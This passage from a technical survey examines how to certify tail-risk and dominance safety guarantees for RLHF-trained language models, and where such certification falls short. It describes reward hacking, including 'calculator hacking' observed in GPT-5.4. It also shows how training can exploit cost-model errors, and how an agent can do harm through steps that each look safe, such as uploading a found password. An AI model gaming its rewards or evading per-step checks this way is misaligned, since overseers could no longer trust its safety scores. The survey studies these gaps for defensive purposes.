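HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds $\tau$ is at most $\delta$, but this guarantee does not cover the tail. The candidate policy from the running example has an average cost of −12 and a standard deviation of 24. With 4,000 safety prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the upper bound on its expected cost would be about −11.5, so it would pass a limit of $\tau = -10$ despite its much worse tail.

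The training constraint would be stricter. With batches of 64 responses and the paper's settings, $K(\delta)$ is about 0.69, and the left-hand side for the candidate is about 4.5, far above the limit. Penalizing the spread therefore discourages some extreme failures, but it also penalizes unusually low costs, and the final test does not certify the spread.

With a small change, the test would apply to CVaR. For any fixed threshold $b$, the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives a value at least as large as CVaR, so a developer could choose $b$ in advance, compute an upper bound on the average of $(C-b)_+$, divide it by $1-\alpha$ and add $b$. For the candidate at level 0.9, with $b = 0$ and 4,000 prompts, the bound is about 63.6, close to the true value of 60. At level 0.999, dividing by $1-\alpha$ multiplies the sampling error by 1,000, and only about four responses fall in the tail.

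The t-test also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when a few extreme costs dominate the average. As an alternative, Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the cost. For costs between −100 and 100, it raises the candidate's margin from about 0.5 to 3.4.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just enough to support the claimed maximum of 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. With Llama-3.2-3B, each method was run once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

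The limits are hard to interpret because this cost model learned only from comparisons, so it has no meaningful zero. The guarantee also covers only one use of the safety set. If a developer retrained after every failure and tested ten independent candidates, each just over the limit, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 65%, even if each test used fresh safety prompts.

### Filtering responses to control a tail measure

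*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) certifies a tail measure by filtering a model's responses, leaving the model unchanged. The method treats human ratings of harm as the truth and an automated score as a cheap substitute. It finds a cutoff $\lambda$ on the automated score such that the responses scoring below it have an acceptable tail of human ratings.

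To choose the cutoff $\lambda$, the developer collects several responses to each of $n$ prompts and has people rate the responses. For each possible $\lambda$, the developer assigns each prompt the worst human rating among its responses with an automated score below $\lambda$, or zero if there are none. Raising $\lambda$ admits more responses, so these worst ratings never fall.

The procedure then estimates a distortion risk measure, which is like a spectral measure except that its weights $w$ may fall as costs rise, so VaR also qualifies. Like Acerbi's estimator, the procedure weights the sorted worst ratings $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$:

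$$\hat{R}(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^n \left[W\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) - W\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right)\right] r_{(i)}, \qquad W(q) = \int_0^q w(u)\,du.$$

An L-statistic is a weighted sum of sorted observations. Its upper confidence bound is $\hat{R}(\lambda) + z_{1-\delta}\,\hat{\sigma}(\lambda)/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ is a normal quantile. For CVaR, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the ratings after every rating below the estimated VaR is raised to the VaR, divided by $1-\alpha$. With 6,000 prompts, 95% confidence and $\hat{\sigma} = 1$, the bound is 0.021 above the estimate.

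The developer starts with $\lambda$ at the strictest cutoff and raises it, stopping just before the bound exceeds the target. Because the true risk rises with $\lambda$, this search needs no correction for the many cutoffs it tries. Once deployed, the model generates responses to a prompt until one scores below $\lambda$. If a quarter of its responses to a prompt qualify, this takes four attempts on average.

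The guarantee holds even if the automated score matches human judgement poorly, though filtering then becomes less efficient. It requires bounded ratings, a continuous distribution of ratings, and new prompts from the same distribution as the rated ones. Prompts with no qualifying response all receive exactly zero, which violates the continuity assumption, but this should matter little for CVaR if the zeros lie well below the tail.

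Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem for the L-statistic is asymptotic, so coverage approaches the stated confidence as the number of prompts grows. At level 0.999, six of 6,000 prompts fall in the tail, which is too few to rely on a normal approximation.

The experiments used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 60% to choose the cutoff and the rest for testing, with responses from Llama 2 7B. A toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data provided the automated score. At CVaR levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the method kept CVaR on the test prompts at or below targets from 0.15 to 0.35. It needed less sampling when the two scores agreed more closely. The results are encouraging for a broad tail, but the experiments did not test rare failures or use real human ratings.

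### What a certified dominance claim would need

Chen and colleagues compared their bound with two more conservative ones that hold for every weighting at once. Such bounds are relevant to dominance, which makes a claim about the whole distribution. The simpler one uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true distribution function lies within

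$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed one at every cost. For 10,000 responses and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 0.0136. The upper bound on the quantile at level $q$ is then the observed quantile at level $q + 0.0136$. At level 0.99 this would be the quantile at level 1.0036, which does not exist. The band therefore gives no upper limit on the costs of the worst 1% of responses, apart from any ceiling built into the score.

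To certify that a trained policy is safer than the reference policy at first order, a developer needs an upper band for one and a lower band for the other. If each one-sided band has 97.5% confidence, the two together give 95% confidence, and each has the same width as above. The trained policy's observed share of responses above a threshold must be at least $2\epsilon$ lower than the reference policy's. If fewer than 2.7% of the reference policy's responses exceed the threshold, a gap that large is impossible, even when none of the trained policy's responses exceed it.

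| Responses from each policy | Top share with no upper limit on cost | Top share where dominance is impossible to certify | Bound on the failure rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.36% | 2.72% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.43% | 0.86% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |

The bands may fail to certify a real improvement even outside this range. Suppose both policies have normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 20, and training lowers every quantile by 10. With 10,000 responses from each policy, the bands would typically certify the improvement only up to about the 0.96 quantile.

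The last column of the table shows how imprecise the DKW band is in the tail. This is because its width is the same everywhere, although sampling error in a distribution function is much smaller near the ends. Suppose that costs cannot exceed 100 and that all 10,000 observed costs are zero or lower. The DKW bound on CVaR at level 0.9 is still 13.6, whereas the bound on the failure rate limits CVaR to about 0.3. Chen and colleagues' second alternative, based on the Berk-Jones statistic, is tighter at the extremes.

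A developer who fixes a range of thresholds in advance can avoid confidence bands by testing each threshold at the 5% level and claiming dominance over the range only if every test passes. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure rules out the claim. But if the two policies exceed a threshold equally often, the chance that all $k$ exceedances come from the reference policy is $2^{-k}$, so a test needs at least five exceedances to pass, even when all of them come from the reference policy. With 10,000 responses from each policy, the test therefore cannot establish dominance further into the tail than the worst 0.05% of the reference policy's responses.

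No sample size is enough to certify full first-order dominance, because there are always thresholds that no observed response exceeds. Certifying second-order dominance also requires an upper bound on the cost, because the average excess over a threshold depends on how bad the unseen responses are.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Developers can estimate the probability of rarer harms by sampling from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference. RePULSe uses this method, called importance sampling, for training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for measurement. They make an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample responses from that version, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability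 under the unsafe one. If half of 500 responses are harmful and each of those is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, the estimated probability of harm is $250/(5{,}000 \times 500)$, or 1 in 10,000.

The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The comparison is a weak check for harm probabilities near 1 in 10,000, because it used 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, which would contain one harmful response on average. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

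Such estimates matter because a model's most likely answer can be harmless even when other answers it might give are harmful. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 samples per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Paraphrasing one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised Phi-4's estimated probability of harm from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.15%.

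Other methods look for rare failures across prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns a distribution that favours prompts likely to cause errors and corrects for it in the same way. For error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. At 0.01%, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million responses to reach this precision. Among models with accuracies above 99.9%, estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

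Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. Their method, RARETRAP, keeps the prompts that produced the most severe responses, generates new prompts near them, and repeats. If each of three stages keeps the worst 10% and 20% of the final sample passes the target threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. The method needs only a model's responses, and as few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But the experiments measured excessively long and repetitive output, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

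### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Extrapolation can estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a larger set than the one tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest values of $-\log(-\log p)$ should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in a test and extend it. If the highest probability is about $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000, the forecast for the highest probability is 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

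The method was tested on Claude models, with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. Forecasts made from 900 prompts for a deployment of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal model fitted to all the prompts.

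Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and looked for a key word. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 were correct 75% of the time. All the experiments drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, whereas real attackers adapt to the model.

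Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) draw their test prompts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they take conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next response, and count the failures. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. In categories that also had a conventional evaluation, and where the frequency of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the conventional evaluation. Predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the observed ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

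Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the upper bound that 100,000 responses with no cases would give. The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

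## What cost scores, pooled prompts and the reference leave uncontrolled

Suppose a trained policy is safer than the reference policy at first order, exactly and with no sampling error. This means only that one cost model, scoring single responses to one set of prompts, gives the trained policy scores no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile level. The trained policy can still do more harm than the reference policy if the scores are wrong or the harm has moved to other prompts. It can also be dangerous because the reference policy was dangerous, or because people use it in ways the prompt set did not cover.

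### What comparisons leave out

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses an example with two models to show why it matters that comparisons do not record the size of a difference. The first model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 on an invented scale. The second improves two other answers by 0.2 each, so it wins two of the three comparisons. The paper proves that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always choose the model its developer would prefer.

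How often annotators choose a response is a poor guide to how much better it is. They would reject an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice almost every time, though the advice could do far more harm. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the frequency is unknown. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that two populations can produce identical comparison data even when one cares much more about the outcome.

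First-order dominance may still have this problem, even though it depends only on how the costs rank the responses. It ranks responses to different prompts together, but annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The safety labels determine which side of zero a response's cost should be on, but two equally harmful answers to different prompts could still have costs of 5 and 25.

One option is to collect better labels. Whitfill and Slocum showed five annotators more than 25,000 pairs of responses and asked how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. This took 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with a 56% lower squared error than one trained on comparisons, although this test favours the model trained on the same kind of label. Nobody paid the amounts they stated, and a user's willingness to pay may not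 reflect harm to other people.

Numerical ratings can also be noisier than comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that comparisons gave more accurate estimates when annotators made few enough comparison mistakes. A developer could therefore keep comparisons for most responses and ask for severity ratings only for the worst ones, using one scale for all prompts.

### Errors that training finds

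Training searches for responses with low cost scores, and some score low only because the cost model underestimates their harm. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks use a fixed set of outputs, while training applies the model to whatever the policy currently produces. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), ranking accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally harmful to training. Versions of the metric that account for each mistake's effect on training usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

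Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the errors at the extreme end of the scores. They consider best-of-N selection, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The safety equivalent is to pick the response with the lowest cost. The chance that the chosen response comes from the top share $\delta$ of scores is

$$1-(1-\delta)^N.$$

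If the reward model is wrong only about its top 0.1% of scores, the error affects about 6% of choices at $N = 64$ and 63% at $N = 1{,}000$. The same error would barely change the model's average accuracy on a test.

The effect of increasing $N$ depends on the errors in the scores. Suppose first that the errors are independent of true quality. If they are normally distributed, increasing $N$ keeps helping. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the benefit levels off. If they follow a power law, whose tails are heavier still, the chosen response is eventually no better on average than a random one. When the errors are instead largest for the worst responses, even normal errors can make selection worse than random. This may be common, since *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that incorrect responses had lower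 average scores than correct ones but often had more variable scores.

Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. All six were in code generation, so the problem was limited to one task. With the reward model Starling-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. But these tests measured correctness, and a cost model for harm may behave differently.

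Results for other kinds of scoring are less reassuring. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that rewards based on written rubrics agreed with the judge on 40.3% to 49.2% of pairs among high-reward responses. Rubrics refined with better example responses did best.

A developer can train several cost models and use the highest score. If five models each independently underrate 10% of harmful responses, all five underrate only 1 in 100,000. But models trained on the same labels may all underrate the same 10%. Gui and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced exploitation of such errors in some settings. Having people check the policy's lowest-cost responses during training would address the shared errors but require more annotation. How optimization amplifies reward errors remains an open problem, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's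 statistical foundations.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail to contain scoring errors when they are heavy-tailed, that is, when the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero, without being any better than the reference policy in true quality.

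The proof moves a little probability to responses with extreme scores. Suppose that under the reference policy a score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, for every $t \ge 1$, and that a new policy raises this probability to $10/t$ at one large threshold:

| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
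|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.082 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 4.6 |

With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the first policy gains 20 points and incurs a KL penalty of 0.008. If scores instead exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same change at $t = 1{,}000$ would gain 10 points and have a KL divergence of about 10.

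An error of this kind in the cost model could also let a policy satisfy some safety constraints. If every reference cost is 0 and 1% of the trained policy's responses receive a mistaken cost of −1,000, the average cost falls by 10 and RAD's unweighted improvement gap reaches 10. Those responses don't affect CVaR at level 0.9 or the deterioration gap, so constraints on either one are harder to satisfy through such errors. But no constraint on cost prevents the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

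The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed and has no upper limit. They doubt that the errors are independent of true quality in practice.

Two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. Their scores for typical text looked roughly normally distributed. In a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards, using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and add 13.35 to the KL divergence. These tests measured rewards, not the errors in them, and did not include cost models. Bounding the score removes the problem of heavy tails. For costs, a floor is enough to stop training from exploiting extreme negative scores.

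Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different penalty. For an order $a > 1$, the Rényi divergence is

$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{a-1}\right].$$

The order-2 divergence averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes a response that has become thousands of times as likely much more than the KL divergence does. In the table, it stays at 4.6 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the order-2 divergence bounds the gain in average reward for a family of heavy tails called sub-Weibull. This family excludes power laws like the one in the table, and for slightly heavier power laws the order-2 divergence would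 also shrink toward zero.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, each reward was raised to a power of up to 10, keeping its sign, to make the tails artificially heavy. This preserved the ranking of all responses. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued, whereas with a Rényi penalty it stayed much more stable. Similar behaviour appeared when the policy exploited a weakness in the reward model itself. The contrast suggests an advantage of RAD's rank-based bonus, which would stay almost the same if the costs were transformed in this way.

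### Wrong labels in a CVaR objective

Labelling mistakes matter more when training concentrates on the worst outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse an agent that maximizes its average return over the worst share $p$ of episodes. After each of $K$ episodes, the agent receives one label comparing that episode with a fixed reference episode. An adversary who sees the correct label may flip it, up to $C$ times in total.

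The analysis assumes that the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features and adds up over the steps of an episode. The agent must know an upper limit on $C$ and solve its planning problem exactly. If it also knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy, is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac{d}{m}\sqrt{\frac{K}{p}} \;+\; \frac{dC}{m\,p},$$

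leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $m$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities.

The second term, which comes from the flipped labels, grows with $1/p$ because CVaR can multiply an outcome's weight by up to $1/p$. If wrong labels make the cost model score every response in the worst tenth 5 points too low, and these responses remain the worst tenth, the estimated average cost is 0.5 too low and the CVaR is 5 too low. The first term, ordinary statistical uncertainty, grows only with $1/\sqrt{p}$ because the weights must average 1 and so cannot be large everywhere. Moving from the average to the worst 1% multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100.

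Large reward gaps are a problem here too, because they make the slope $m$ small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the slope is 0.25 for two equal rewards but about 0.000045 for rewards 10 points apart. If episode rewards can differ by 10 points, both terms are about 5,500 times as large as they would be with a slope of 0.25.

Ni and Lai limit the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features. In a small simulation with 20 flips in 6,000 episodes and $p = 0.2$, this roughly halved the regret, from 5,367–5,505 to 2,603–2,700. A version that ignored the possibility of flips sometimes had lower regret, but with 80 flips its confidence set missed the true reward in every trial. The bound does not apply to neural cost models, which are not linear in known features, but the multiplication by up to $1/p$ still applies because it follows from the definition of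 CVaR.

### Harm that moves between prompts

Because Chittepu and colleagues pool the costs of all prompts, RAD's constraint can hold while harm moves from one group of prompts to another. Suppose three groups of prompts are equally common and each always leads to the same cost:

| Prompts | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0 | 20 |
| Chemistry | 20 | 0 |
| Everyday | 0 | −30 |

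The medical and chemistry prompts have swapped cost scores, so their combined distribution is unchanged. The improvement gap is 10 and the deterioration gap is zero when the everyday prompts are included. The trained policy satisfies both RAD's constraint and full first-order dominance, even though its answers to medical questions are now much more harmful.

Changes of this kind can go unnoticed during training because the average can improve while many prompts get worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. This was a loss on preferences, not a measure of harm.

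A stricter requirement applies dominance to each prompt:

$$P(C_\theta > t \mid x) \le P(C_{\text{ref}} > t \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and threshold } t.$$

Dominance on each prompt implies dominance over any mixture of those prompts, so the policy remains safer than the reference policy however common each prompt becomes. But the requirement reduces helpfulness. If the reference policy always refuses a harmless question at a cost of −15, a useful answer at −12 violates the requirement, although both are safe. Applying the requirement only to cost thresholds above zero would avoid this. The developer also needs many responses to each prompt, and the requirement does not cover prompts outside the test set.

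Constraints on groups of prompts are a practical compromise. A developer could apply a separate constraint to medical questions, or to each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails. Each group then has fewer responses for estimating its tail, and harm can still increase on some prompts in a group if it decreases on others.

When annotators disagree about which response is more harmful, the cost model also combines their judgments into a single score, and the majority's view can prevail. The dominance method of Farajzadeh and colleagues avoids this by giving every user a veto. In their robot task, an idealized method that optimized a weighted combination of the users' true rewards always took the same type of route, while the dominance method kept routes that suited each user.

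This protection can also limit improvement. When the researchers paired new and old routes at random, the two rankers preferred the dominance method's route in 69.2% and 72.1% of cases, compared with 96.6% and 40.8% for the self-play method. If two users rank all outputs in opposite orders, the dominance method cannot change any output's probability. BeaverTails annotators often disagreed about which response was more harmful, so a rule requiring unanimity among many of them would permit few changes. Grouping annotators with similar views would permit more.

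### Relative and absolute limits

A policy can be safer than a poor reference policy and still give many unsafe responses. RAD's reference policy gave unsafe responses 45% of the time. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF compare the average cost with a fixed number instead of a reference policy.

An absolute limit requires a cost model with a meaningful zero. If the model overestimates every response's cost by 8 points, a limit of 0 is in effect a limit of −8, but the differences between two policies' quantiles stay the same. Pandit and colleagues found a large error of this type when they tested a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled responses. It classified all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. At these error rates, a policy that gave unsafe responses 5% of the time would appear to give them 91% of the time.

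Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival cost model, which misclassified only 22 of the safe responses, compared with 422 for the Safe RLHF model. But the rival missed 8 unsafe responses, while the Safe RLHF model missed none. Those 8 errors could matter more than the 422 for a constraint on rare harm, because training can exploit a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe. The Safe RLHF model's errors may also be specific to that model, since RAD's cost model judged most of the reference policy's responses safe.

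A developer can combine the two kinds of limit, because the benchmark in a dominance constraint does not have to come from a model. It could be a target distribution in which at most 1% of responses have a cost above 0, at most 0.1% have a cost above 10, and none has a cost above 20. The constraint would then limit the whole upper end of the distribution in absolute terms. It would still depend on where the cost model sets zero, and a developer might find that no useful policy satisfies it.

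### Attackers and long sessions

An attacker can repeatedly send the prompt that works best. A prompt that is rare in the test set can then make up all of the attacker's traffic, an increase far beyond the tenfold that CVaR at level 0.9 allows for. Requiring dominance for each prompt would help with prompts in the set, but only relative to the reference policy. New attack prompts require new tests. An absolute limit on the worst known attacks would be more informative than a limit on all prompts together.

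Risk also accumulates over ordinary use. Suppose each response independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and that harmful responses have a cost of 60 and all others a cost of 0. The CVaR of single responses at level 0.9 is only 0.06. In a session of 1,000 responses, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 9.5%. If a session's cost is that of its worst response, the CVaR of sessions at the same level is about 57. To keep the chance of a harmful response in such a session below 1%, the rate per response would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so most sessions would be safer than this calculation suggests and a few would be much more dangerous.

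Taking the worst response as the cost of the session misses harm that builds up from harmless-looking steps. An agent might find a password, copy it into a file and upload the file, and a cost model that scores each step alone might rate all three as safe. Ni and Lai apply CVaR to whole episodes, which is the right unit for such tasks. But their reward sums the scores of individual steps, so it captures harmful combinations only if the description of each step includes what came before. A cost model for agents would have to learn from people's judgements of complete sessions, which take longer to read and label than single answers.
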